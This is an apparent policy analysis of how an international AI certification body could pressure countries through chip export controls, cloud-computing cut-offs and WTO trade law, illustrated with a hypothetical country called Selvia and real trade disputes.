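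Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that, a data centre looks much like any other building. Today, a site just under that size would need over nine months to perform 10^26 FLOP. But if better methods cut the compute needed for an equally capable model to an eighth, the same site could train one in 36 days.

Within a year, a certifying body could probably learn where most newly sold chips were, who had bought them and how much computing each large cloud customer used. It could not confirm that a country had no other chips. This information might be enough to certify Selvia, which has one known data centre, but it would not be enough for a country the size of China.

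### China's own chips

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips. It reportedly produced about 200,000 in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 in 2025. Its chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so total computing power is a better measure of its output than the number of chips.

In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Feith cites the Institute for Progress's estimates of chip production in 2026. The estimates are equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300s for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. Huawei would add only 1 or 2 per cent as much computing power as the United States. If a B300 does about 2.5 times as much work as the older H100, Huawei's output is roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents.

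This would add 8 to 21 per cent to the chips already in China at the end of 2025. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is probably one of the main limits on production, since China can't freely buy it abroad and its own manufacturers are only beginning to produce it in quantity. If those manufacturers succeed in making more, chip production could rise quickly in 2027 and 2028.

### How long is a cut-off country held back?

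Imagine that training a certain kind of model takes 30 times the compute a country has, and that the country can't get any more chips. Better training methods reduce the compute needed threefold each year. After one year the country needs ten times what it has, after two years 3.3 times, and after three years 1.1 times. It catches up in about three years and one month. The general formula is

delay in years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly reduction)

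where the gap is the compute needed today divided by what the country has. Because of the logarithms, the delay rises slowly as the gap grows. Making the gap ten times larger adds only about two years at this rate.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, provides a standard measurement of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Using more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, they found that it halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, it fell by a factor of 2.8 each year.

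The table applies these rates to three gaps. Selvia's 5,000 chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so its gap is 6 for a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train and 58 for one that takes 10^27.

| How fast compute needs fall | Gap of 6 | Gap of 30 | Gap of 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every 14 months | 3.0 years | 5.7 years | 6.8 years |
| Halve every 8 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 3.9 years |
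| Fall threefold a year | 1.6 years | 3.1 years | 3.7 years |
| Halve every 5 months | 1.1 years | 2.0 years | 2.4 years |
| Fall tenfold a year | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 1.8 years |

The last row goes beyond the measured range. The data end in 2023, and developers now use AI for a growing share of their research, so needs may now be falling faster. But a cut-off country benefits only from methods it can learn or invent. If the leading companies keep their best methods secret, Selvia's needs could fall much more slowly.

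Making chips domestically shortens the delay. If needs halve every eight months, a country with a gap of 30 would catch up in 3.3 years, or in 2.7 years if it could also increase its chip stock by a quarter every year. Selvia makes no chips, and some of those it has will fail, so its delay would be slightly longer than the table shows.

Without smuggling, China would have had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of 1.9 million. By the same formula, making up that difference through better methods would take around five months.

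The formula can also overstate the delay, as it seems to have done for China. American cloud companies owned more than eight times as much AI computing power as China had at home, which implies a delay of about two years if both sides devoted the same share to training. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind. Chinese companies had rented chips abroad, learned from published research and trained on American models' answers. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers rather than train models. A country can do well with fewer chips if it concentrates them on a few projects.

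### Why train a model when you can download one?

These delays apply only if Selvia trains its own models. It could instead download an open-weight model. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap varies with the task and would widen if leading developers stopped publishing their weights.

Chip restrictions would still limit what Selvia could do with such a model. A data centre with 5,000 chips can run only a limited number of copies at once. That matters if the danger comes from thousands of AI agents working together on a cyberattack, but much less if one copy is enough, for example to help someone design a weapon. Selvia could also fine-tune the model, for instance to remove its safeguards, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train it.

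Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and some of their developers train on rented American chips. Restricting China's access to computing power might therefore slow the development of models that reach every other country. Otherwise, an IAIO would have to persuade China to regulate what its companies publish, because withholding chips from the countries that download the models would come too late.

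### Do the controls work, or do they help China become self-sufficient?

The best evidence that the controls work is how little computing power China has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen. According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would probably not pay if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful.

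Feith also writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If American output keeps growing at that rate, Huawei would fall further behind even if it doubled its output every year. If it quadrupled its output every year, starting from 2 per cent of American output, it would still take more than eight years to catch up.

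Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy slower domestic chips and rewrite their software for them, but they gained one when they could no longer count on Nvidia. James reported in August 2026 that domestic chips were coming to dominate the Chinese market, and Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s suggests that it would accept a shortage now to protect its chipmakers.

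It is hard to know how much of this the controls caused. The Chinese government set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal the next year, long before the controls on AI chips. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to cooperate with that policy, but restrictions on lithography machines and memory made it harder to carry out. So far the second effect looks stronger, because Chinese chipmakers have more willing customers than they can supply. Selling China more Nvidia chips while still restricting lithography machines would take away some of those customers, but would also give Chinese AI developers the computing they need today.

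Most countries that failed certification would have no chip industry to build up, so China is the main country that could become self-sufficient. That would also affect Selvia. While China can't meet its own demand, it has few good AI chips to export, and Selvia has no alternative supplier. Once Chinese factories have chips to spare, an uncertified country could buy them, and the IAIO's members would lose much of their leverage unless China joined too.

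## Are such restrictions lawful without a Council decision?

If the Security Council ordered every state to stop selling chips to Selvia, exporters would not have to worry about breaking trade treaties. Article 103 of the UN Charter puts Charter duties above all other treaty duties. States that act without the Council need another legal basis, and they have three options:

- **An unfriendly but lawful act.** A state may stop trading with another for almost any reason, unless it has promised not to.
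- **A restriction that a trade treaty permits.** The state has promised to trade freely, but the treaty makes exceptions, for example for health or security.
- **A countermeasure.** The state breaks an obligation, which would normally be illegal, because the other state broke one first.

Whether an embargo is lawful can depend on the treaties a country has already signed. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that an American embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the general rule against intervening in other countries' affairs, because a state without a treaty commitment need not keep trading. But the court found that the embargo did violate a friendship treaty the two countries had signed in 1956.

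Most countries have made much broader promises by joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has more than 160 members. A government can safely withhold from a fellow member things it never promised, such as technical help or subsidised access to a model. It is freer to restrict trade with countries outside the WTO, such as Iran and North Korea.

### The import ban and the shrimp case

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods, forbids members from banning or limiting imports or exports, except through duties and taxes. If a member gives one country's products an advantage, Article I requires it to give the same advantage to similar products from every other member. A ban on goods from uncertified countries would probably violate both articles, so it would need an exception.

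In a legal appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that Article XX of the GATT would provide an exception. It permits measures necessary to protect life or health, as long as they are not arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or disguised protectionism. WTO judges decide what is necessary by weighing the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the trade controls they propose would probably pass this test if the controls reduced the risks from AI.

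The appendix doesn't discuss *US–Shrimp*, although that case involved a very similar scheme. A 1989 American law banned shrimp from countries that the US government had not certified as protecting sea turtles. To get a certificate, most governments had to make their fishermen fit nets with escape hatches for turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the ban served the conservation of natural resources, a purpose covered by Article XX, even though the ban depended on how fishermen caught the shrimp and how their governments regulated them. This helps the IAIO's case, since Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions "arguably" extend to production methods.

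The United States still lost because it had run the scheme unfairly. According to the WTO, the United States gave countries in the western hemisphere, mainly in the Caribbean, technical and financial help and more time to adapt, but did not offer the same to the four Asian countries. *The WTO Appellate Body In Shrimp/Turtle* explains that American officials also applied a rigid standard and failed to consider all the conservation measures that exporting countries already had. They also kept out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the exporting country was uncertified.

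The United States then agreed to revise its rules to certify programmes that protected turtles about as well as its own, and to admit individual shipments of turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries. Malaysia complained again, but in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme. The IATP, an American policy institute, reports that the judges noted the new scheme's greater flexibility.

An IAIO could copy most of this. It could accept the EU's rules as equivalent to licensing and offer every country the same help and deadlines. Admitting products from careful companies in uncertified countries would be harder, because someone would have to inspect those companies' models directly, which Trager and colleagues wanted to avoid. It would also put less pressure on those countries' governments to reform.

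An AI ban would also face a stricter test than the shrimp ban, which, as a conservation measure, only had to relate to its goal. The AI ban would be a health measure, so it would have to be necessary. If importers can't tell which goods involve uncertified AI, the ban may contribute too little to safety to meet that test. A country without its own licensing system would also struggle to justify excluding foreign models for lacking a licence.

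Members also couldn't exempt friendly countries from the restrictions. In 2007 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres could be necessary to protect health, because discarded tyres can catch fire and mosquitoes breed in them. But Brazil had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc, and the judges ruled this unjustifiable discrimination.

### When does a standard count as international?

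Trager and colleagues also rely on the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers rules about products and how companies make them. If a rule serves a goal such as safety and follows a relevant international standard, the agreement presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The IAIO could write such standards, and a country that challenged a rule based on them would have to rebut this presumption.

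However, the agreement recognises only standards from bodies open to every WTO member. In 2012 the Appellate Body refused to treat a dolphin-safe label for tuna as an international standard, because new countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. If a small group of countries founded the IAIO and chose whom to admit, its standards could be rejected for the same reason. The agreement also may not cover a requirement about a foreign government's regulator rather than a product.

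### China's case against the chip controls

GATT's ban on trade restrictions mentions export licences. China cited this ban on 12 December 2022, when it complained to the WTO about the chip controls the United States had introduced that October. China also argued that the United States was treating exports to China worse than similar exports to other WTO members.

The United States replied that national security is a political matter that the WTO cannot review. China has expanded its complaint several times, most recently in January 2025. When Jaffe (2026) analysed the case in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, it had not gone to a panel, the group of experts who give the first ruling. The US Trade Representative still described the case as pending in *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*.

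Jaffe considers the question surprisingly close. Panels have ruled that a licensing system restricts trade if officials can refuse licences at their discretion. In 1988 a panel even objected to Japan's delays of up to three months in licensing chip exports. But no panel has decided whether this reasoning applies to controls imposed for national security. When Czechoslovakia challenged American controls on exports to eastern Europe in 1949, GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 without examining whether the United States had broken the equal-treatment rule.

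The outcome would probably depend on Article XXI, the security exception, which allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Trager and colleagues quote these words but leave out the conditions that follow. The action must concern either nuclear materials or trade in arms or other supplies for a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

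*Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019) showed that this list matters. Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel had no power to review a security measure. The panel disagreed and decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It let Russia judge what its own security required, as long as Russia acted in good faith and the measure was a plausible response to the emergency. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was clearly an emergency.

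Later panels also reviewed such claims, as Jaffe describes.

| Measure | Year of ruling | Did the panel find an emergency? | Did the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's limits on transit from Ukraine | 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia's obstacles to Qatari lawsuits over copyright | 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster | 2020 | Yes | No |
| US tariffs on steel and aluminium | 2022 | No | No |
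| US rule that Hong Kong goods carry the label "China" | 2022 | No | No |

In the Hong Kong case, the panel required a situation "of the utmost gravity", with relations between states at or near breakdown. Jaffe therefore thinks the United States should defend its chip controls mainly as limits on military supplies, since the Chinese military has reportedly obtained banned Nvidia chips. That defence might also cover the new licences for sales to countries such as Malaysia, because the exception includes goods that reach a military indirectly.

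The security exception would be little use against Selvia, whose only fault is a weak civilian regulator. A failed audit isn't an emergency in international relations, although an uncertified company about to release a model capable of mass killing might create one. In routine cases, exporting countries would have to rely on the health exception and satisfy its fairness conditions. The appendix is too confident on this point, because the IAIO's laws would cut off supplies automatically, whether or not an emergency existed.

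### Cloud computing

A separate agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), covers cloud computing. Each member lists the services it will open to foreign companies, so obligations vary between members.

The closest precedent for blocking uncertified chatbots is a case that Antigua and Barbuda brought against American bans on online gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body treated a complete ban as a quota of zero in a sector the United States had opened. It accepted that the ban could be necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies, which seemed to be allowed to take online bets on horse races. A government that had opened its market for computer services would likewise need an exception to block foreign chatbots, and would have to hold domestic developers to the same standard.

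A government would face less legal risk if it stopped its own companies from renting computing to Selvia. GATS has no general ban on export restrictions, and its equal-treatment rule protects foreign services and the companies that supply them, not foreign customers. China's complaint cites only one GATS provision, which concerns the fair administration of rules. Withholding cloud computing is therefore probably the IAIO's safest measure legally as well as its fastest.

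This advantage doesn't fully extend to the American remote-access rule of November 2026, because that rule works by placing conditions on chip exports, which GATT covers.

### The waiver for conflict diamonds

IAIO members could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking the WTO to waive its rules, as members of the Kimberley Process did in 2003. The process is meant to stop rebels from funding wars with rough diamonds. Its members must certify their exports and may trade rough diamonds only with each other. A member can also lose access to this market. The process stopped exports from the Central African Republic after rebels overthrew the government in 2013, and lifted the embargo in 2024, according to IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*.

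The WTO waiver allows the governments it covers to refuse diamonds from non-members without having to prove that an exception applies. The EU cites the waiver to justify its own restrictions in a WTO database entry, *European Union #229 (v.4)*.

A waiver would be harder to get for AI. Three-quarters of WTO members can formally grant one, but they normally decide by consensus, so China or the United States could probably stop it. It was easier for conflict diamonds because few governments wanted to defend them and the Security Council had already banned rebel diamonds from Angola and Sierra Leone. The Kimberley Process also needs consensus to change its rules. The Northern Miner's *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamonds* reports that in 2025 its members failed for the third year running to agree on a wider definition of a conflict diamond.

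Without a waiver, the IAIO would have a stronger legal case for restrictions against its own members than against outsiders. The WTO's guide to trade and the environment, written some years ago, says that measures under an environmental treaty are unlikely to cause trouble between countries that have signed it. The guide expresses more concern about measures against countries that have not signed. A country that never joined the IAIO could argue that it had never agreed to its standards or penalties.

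### Winning a case without a remedy

Even if China won its chip case at the WTO, it might get nothing from the ruling. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which leaves the ruling without legal force and prevents the winner from getting permission to retaliate.

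On 30 January 2026, in a dispute with China, a panel found that American clean-energy subsidies broke WTO rules (Zhou, *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, 2026). The United States appealed (SUFE, *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*). In May, members were still discussing reform of the dispute settlement system (WTO, *Members consider Chinese request for dispute panel*, 2026).

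The EU, China and several dozen other WTO members have set up a substitute appeals system, which the United States has not joined. China could therefore get an enforceable ruling against an EU ban on its AI, but not against the same ban in the United States. It could also retaliate without a ruling. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new chip controls, though it has since eased some of its restrictions.

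### Who may take countermeasures?

States may take countermeasures only against a state that has broken an obligation. The IAIO's members could not use them to make a country join, because a country that never agreed to join breaks no obligation by staying out.

The usual guide to countermeasures is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts often cite them. Under the articles, an injured state must ask the offender to comply before taking countermeasures. The countermeasures must be proportionate, aim at compliance and not involve force, and they must stop once the offender complies.

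Suppose Selvia had signed a treaty promising to control its data centre, and then let a company train a dangerous model there. Although Arden has suffered no particular harm, it can demand under Article 48 that Selvia stop if the treaty protects a common interest. It is an open question whether Arden can also respond by breaking its own obligations to Selvia. Article 54 refers only to "lawful measures" by such states, without settling whether these include countermeasures. In 2001, the Commission thought there was too little state practice to recognise a clear right to take countermeasures in such cases.

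States have taken more such measures since, notably in 2022, when Western governments froze Russia's central-bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine. Martin Dawidowicz had already concluded in *Third-Party Countermeasures in International Law* (2017) that international law permits countermeasures by states that are not themselves injured. Governments still disagree. In 2019 Estonia said that states could take countermeasures to help another state hit by a cyberattack, while France said they could not.

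Careful drafting might avoid the question. Under Article 42, every party counts as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the others, and the Commission gave disarmament treaties as an example. A treaty to halt frontier training could qualify, since each country would stop only because the others did, but a treaty that only required competent regulators probably would not.

A countermeasure could still fail at the WTO. In 2006 Mexico defended a tax on certain soft drinks as a response to American breaches of another trade agreement, NAFTA. The Appellate Body rejected the defence and said that WTO judges should not have to settle disputes under other treaties.

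### The dispute over unilateral coercive measures

China and many developing countries object to economic pressure without Council approval, even where it breaks no trade treaty. They call it a unilateral coercive measure. In their view, the UN Charter gives the Council responsibility for sanctions so that powerful states can't impose them alone. They also argue that these measures interfere in matters each country should decide for itself, and often hurt ordinary people. The General Assembly regularly passes resolutions condemning such measures, over Western opposition.

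China makes the same argument about chips. Lin (2026) reports in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* that, after the November rule, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and of stretching the concept of national security too far. In June, its commerce ministry had called on Washington to end discriminatory measures, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026).

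Western governments reply that the Charter lets the Council make sanctions compulsory but doesn't forbid states from restricting their own trade. The Nicaragua ruling supports them, and General Assembly resolutions on the subject are not binding. China's ban on gallium exports also had no Council approval. The objection is therefore weak as a general legal claim, though it may still persuade governments not to join an IAIO.

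The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction is stronger, and Western governments have made it too. In 1996 the EU forbade its companies to obey American sanctions laws that punished foreign firms for dealing with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The complaint would largely disappear if the Netherlands and Taiwan passed their own laws against selling to uncertified countries, because each would be regulating its own exporters. It would still apply if the IAIO relied on American law to control chips made in Taiwan.

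## Can market sanctions replace the Council against a major power?

Lawful trade restrictions can replace Council measures only if they put comparable pressure on a country that ignores the rules. The table compares Council measures with market sanctions (certification backed by national trade laws).

| | Council measures | Market sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Who must apply them | Every UN member | Countries that have passed the laws |
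| What triggers them | A threat to the peace, as the Council judges it | A failed audit |
| Fastest response | Days, if the permanent members agree | Hours for cloud computing, years for chips to have their full effect |
| Harshest response | Military force | Loss of AI trade, chips and cloud computing |
| Reach over military AI | The Council can order a state to disarm | Audits exclude it, but armies also need chips |
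| Who can block them | Any permanent member, or any seven of the 15 members | Voters in the certifying body and governments that control supplies |

The Council can move quickly. It imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, and sanctions on North Korea five days after its first nuclear test in October 2006. It took fifteen months to impose sanctions on Iran because the permanent members disagreed.

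The Security Council can also act against military programmes, whereas an IAIO could only refuse to certify a country. In 1991 the Council ordered Iraq to destroy its chemical and biological weapons and admit inspectors, though Iraq had just lost a war.

Security Council sanctions often fail even though they are binding. The Council first sanctioned North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test and had banned most of its exports by 2017, but the country carried out five more tests in that period. The embargo on Iraq caused great hardship among civilians without removing the government. Market sanctions should be judged against this record rather than against the Council's powers under the Charter.

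The Council has more legitimacy in one respect, because nearly every country has accepted the UN Charter. Certification by a group of chip producers would have no such mandate. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an attack on the Pax Silica group in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that taking part in AI governance should not be "a privilege granted by a handful of countries". Critics could say the same of the Council, whose five permanent members include no country from Africa or Latin America.

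### The sanctions that nobody could veto

Diplomats have tried to design Council measures that escape the veto. When the Council suspended its sanctions on Iran in 2015, resolution 2231 let any party to the nuclear deal complain that Iran had seriously broken it. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the suspension. If it didn't, the old sanctions would return automatically, which diplomats called "snapback". A permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and no member could veto their return.

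France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions suspended won only four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won only four, and the sanctions returned the next day.

Russia and China declared void the European governments' move to restore UN sanctions on Iran. They argued that those governments had skipped the nuclear deal's procedure for settling disputes and had broken the deal themselves. In October 2025 they joined Iran in telling the UN that resolution 2231 had expired, and Russia used the same argument in 2026 when it vetoed the panel that would have monitored the sanctions.

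Snapback worked as a voting rule, but it couldn't make Russia or China enforce the result. The EU restored its own sanctions within two days. Japan and Türkiye also froze Iranian assets, citing the UN decision. Türkiye had long objected to American sanctions on Iran, so the Council's authority probably brought in at least one government that would not have joined a purely Western measure.

The mechanism also needs a trigger that other governments accept. The United States tried to use the mechanism in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, and 13 of the other 14 Council members disputed its right to do so.

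An IAIO could issue certificates that expire after, say, two years unless a majority of its board renews them. A powerful country would then have to win a vote to keep its certificate, rather than block a vote to remove it. Requiring consensus for renewal would go too far, because any board member could then end a rival's certificate.

### Where vetoes reappear

A better voting rule would remove only one of the ways a powerful government could block market sanctions. FATF decides by consensus, which kept Russia off its black list. ICAO's majority vote allowed it to formally rebuke Russia, but the penalties still came from national governments.

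Of those governments, the American one matters most for AI chips. Because its export law reaches almost every advanced chip, it can cut off a country even if no other government agrees. If it refused to cut off a favoured ally, Taiwan could in theory stop TSMC from making chips for that ally, but it would be defying its main arms supplier and TSMC's biggest customers. So the United States would in practice have a veto over most chip sanctions.

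South Korea could block much less, since its memory chips are of little use for AI without the processors. An effective ban on cloud computing would require every major host to cooperate, because a single country with large data centres could rent an uncertified country most of what it needed.

A leading AI state could also exempt itself by declaring its frontier projects military, or by refusing audits and relying on other states' need for its products.

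These informal vetoes are harder to see than a veto in the Council, where a permanent member has to vote in public and then face a debate in the General Assembly. A licensing office may never have to announce that it approved a shipment to an uncertified ally.

### A small importer of chips

Market sanctions look strongest against a country such as Selvia, which imports all its chips and sells AI products abroad. The main suppliers could stop new deliveries without the Council's approval. On the earlier assumptions, this would delay Selvia's first frontier model by roughly two to four years. A failed audit would be enough to start the process, even if the problem were an understaffed regulator, which few Council members would call a threat to the peace.

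A powerful ally could still rescue Selvia from the sanctions. Russia and China protected Syria by vetoing Security Council resolutions, but Selvia's ally would need spare chips or data centres. China has few, so for now this kind of protection is harder to get than a veto.

The suppliers would have a worse problem if the danger were immediate, because Selvia's existing 5,000 chips would keep working after a cut-off and no trade law would make its government switch them off. The Council could order a shutdown and inspections, and could authorise force if Selvia refused.

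Trager and colleagues note that all five permanent members of the Security Council want to prevent global catastrophes and to stop smaller actors from using AI to threaten them. The Council might therefore enforce an AI agreement, and it is most likely to do so against small countries. Market sanctions also work best against small countries, and both methods are weakest against the permanent members with the most advanced AI.

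### China and rare earths

The Council cannot act against China without China's consent, so even partial pressure from chip suppliers would be an improvement. But China can retaliate by withholding rare earths, a group of metals used to make powerful magnets for car motors, weapons and industrial machinery. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers in several countries ran short within weeks, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory for a week in May.

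The shortage soon became tied to American chip policy. In late May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restrictions in early July, after the two governments reached an agreement that covered rare earths. Later that month it allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20 chip to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of the deal over magnets. But Nvidia had also lobbied for the sales, and some officials wanted Chinese developers to keep relying on American chips, so the magnets may not have been decisive.

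The link was clearer in the autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any subsidiary they owned at least half of. Ten days later China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing Chinese rare earths, even if these made up only 0.1 per cent of a product's value. Officials would review case by case any use in advanced chips or in AI with potential military applications. The rule resembled the American rule on foreign-made chips. On 30 October Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and each side agreed to suspend its new rule for a year.

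This was a real but limited concession. The United States kept its restrictions on its best AI chips and on chipmaking equipment, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

An IAIO would face the same threat and would have to keep more governments in agreement. Rare-earth controls stopped car factories within weeks, while a chip cut-off takes months or years to slow AI development, so members would feel the retaliation long before China felt the full effect of the sanctions. China could sharply raise E, as defined earlier, for every member that enforced the sanctions and spare those that didn't, which would give each member a reason to leave enforcement to others.

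The United States also used its chip controls to bargain for magnets. Each such bargain makes the controls less useful for getting China to accept safety audits, because Beijing learns that it can get the controls relaxed in other ways. Each side has leverage over the other, but that leverage should shrink as Western governments pay for new mines, refineries and magnet factories and China builds its own chip industry.

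### The United States as violator

The United States has shown how quickly one government can cut off foreign users of AI. On 12 June 2026 its Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer, that it needed a licence to provide its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

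The order followed a report that security researchers at Amazon had found a way round the models' safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the Treasury secretary, and the order came within about a day. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Fable 5 returned to the public after 18 days.

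The order may not have been lawful. The government relied on export-control law, but a foreigner who uses a model on an American server never receives the software itself. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute gave the government this power.

No international body had found fault with any of the countries affected. A certified ally with an excellent regulator would have lost access too. The order shows that withholding a hosted model works almost instantly. It also shows why other governments might hesitate to join a certification system that depends on American suppliers, since passing the audit would not protect their access.

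Suppose the United States breaks the rules, perhaps by letting a developer train a dangerous model without a licence. The IAIO withdraws the country's certificate. Members are then supposed to ban American AI and stop exporting chips and chipmaking tools to the United States.

Few member countries would impose market sanctions on the United States. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Companies in other member countries would have to replace American models with weaker ones or Chinese ones, which might also be uncertified. American cloud companies already own most of the world's AI chips. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines, but ASML needs American parts to build them. The United States could also respond with another order like the one in June.

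A large market such as the EU could credibly fine one American company or keep one unsafe model off its market, as the EU's AI law allows in some circumstances. This might protect Europeans and change how that company behaves, but it would not make the American government regulate other companies.

Losing customers is a more realistic source of pressure on the United States. Rasser warns that unpredictable shutdowns push foreign companies and governments towards cheaper Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers within their borders, keep open-weight models as a backup, and pool resources with their neighbours. These steps would reduce dependence over several years, but they would give countries without frontier developers little influence over what American developers build.

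American law could do more. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews frontier models before release. In an emergency the agency could impose temporary limits, but it would have to publish its findings, and courts could overturn its decisions. The United States and its allies could then recognise each other's evaluations. The plan would later add common testing standards and, eventually, coordinated export controls. This comes close to what an IAIO would want from a national regulator. It would restrain the American government through American courts, which, unlike a foreign certifying body, can order the government to stop.

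### A rival certifier

Countries that distrust American suppliers may soon be able to turn instead to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the countries that signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. More countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

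By November WAICO had 38 founding members. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and Xinhua reported that China was the first country to ratify it. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

WAICO doesn't certify anyone, so it is not yet a rival to the IAIO. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO covers only civilian AI, and its functions include matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, training officials, encouraging open-source development, and aligning national rules and technical standards. The list includes no audits or penalties, and countries don't have to meet any safety standard to join. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, had proposed a much stronger WAICO with authority to monitor countries' compliance.

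China would not have a formal veto in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Members look for consensus first, but if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 founders ratified, a meeting would need 26 of them, and 18 votes could then settle a question. China's influence would come from hosting WAICO and supplying much of what it offers. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), describes WAICO as mostly a container for projects China already runs with individual countries. She thinks Chinese standards might spread along with Chinese models and infrastructure rather than through documents. She also says Washington's abrupt policy changes, including the licences for Anthropic's models, could make China look like the steadier partner.

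Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) likewise describes China's capable, cheap open-weight models as the basis of its influence over the rules. It cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed whether to limit foreign downloads of these models. China could then reserve its best models for friendly countries, and WAICO membership might become a condition for getting them. But China would also lose some of its appeal, since free access is much of what attracts users.

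WAICO could have a legal advantage at the WTO over a small IAIO that chose its own members, because any state can apply to join WAICO. A country could therefore try to defend a trade rule by citing a WAICO standard, but opponents could object that the WAICO Council must approve each application.

Suppose WAICO began certifying countries, and IAIO members and WAICO members each bought half of Selvia's affected exports. Losing either market would cost Selvia $2.5 billion a year. Following the IAIO's rules would cost $2 billion a year, and following WAICO's looser ones would cost $0.5 billion. If Selvia could hold both certificates, it would meet the stricter rules and sell to everyone. But the IAIO might require its members to stop trading AI with countries it hadn't certified, including most of WAICO's members. Selvia would then have to choose, and because the two markets are worth the same,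 it would pick WAICO and save $1.5 billion a year.

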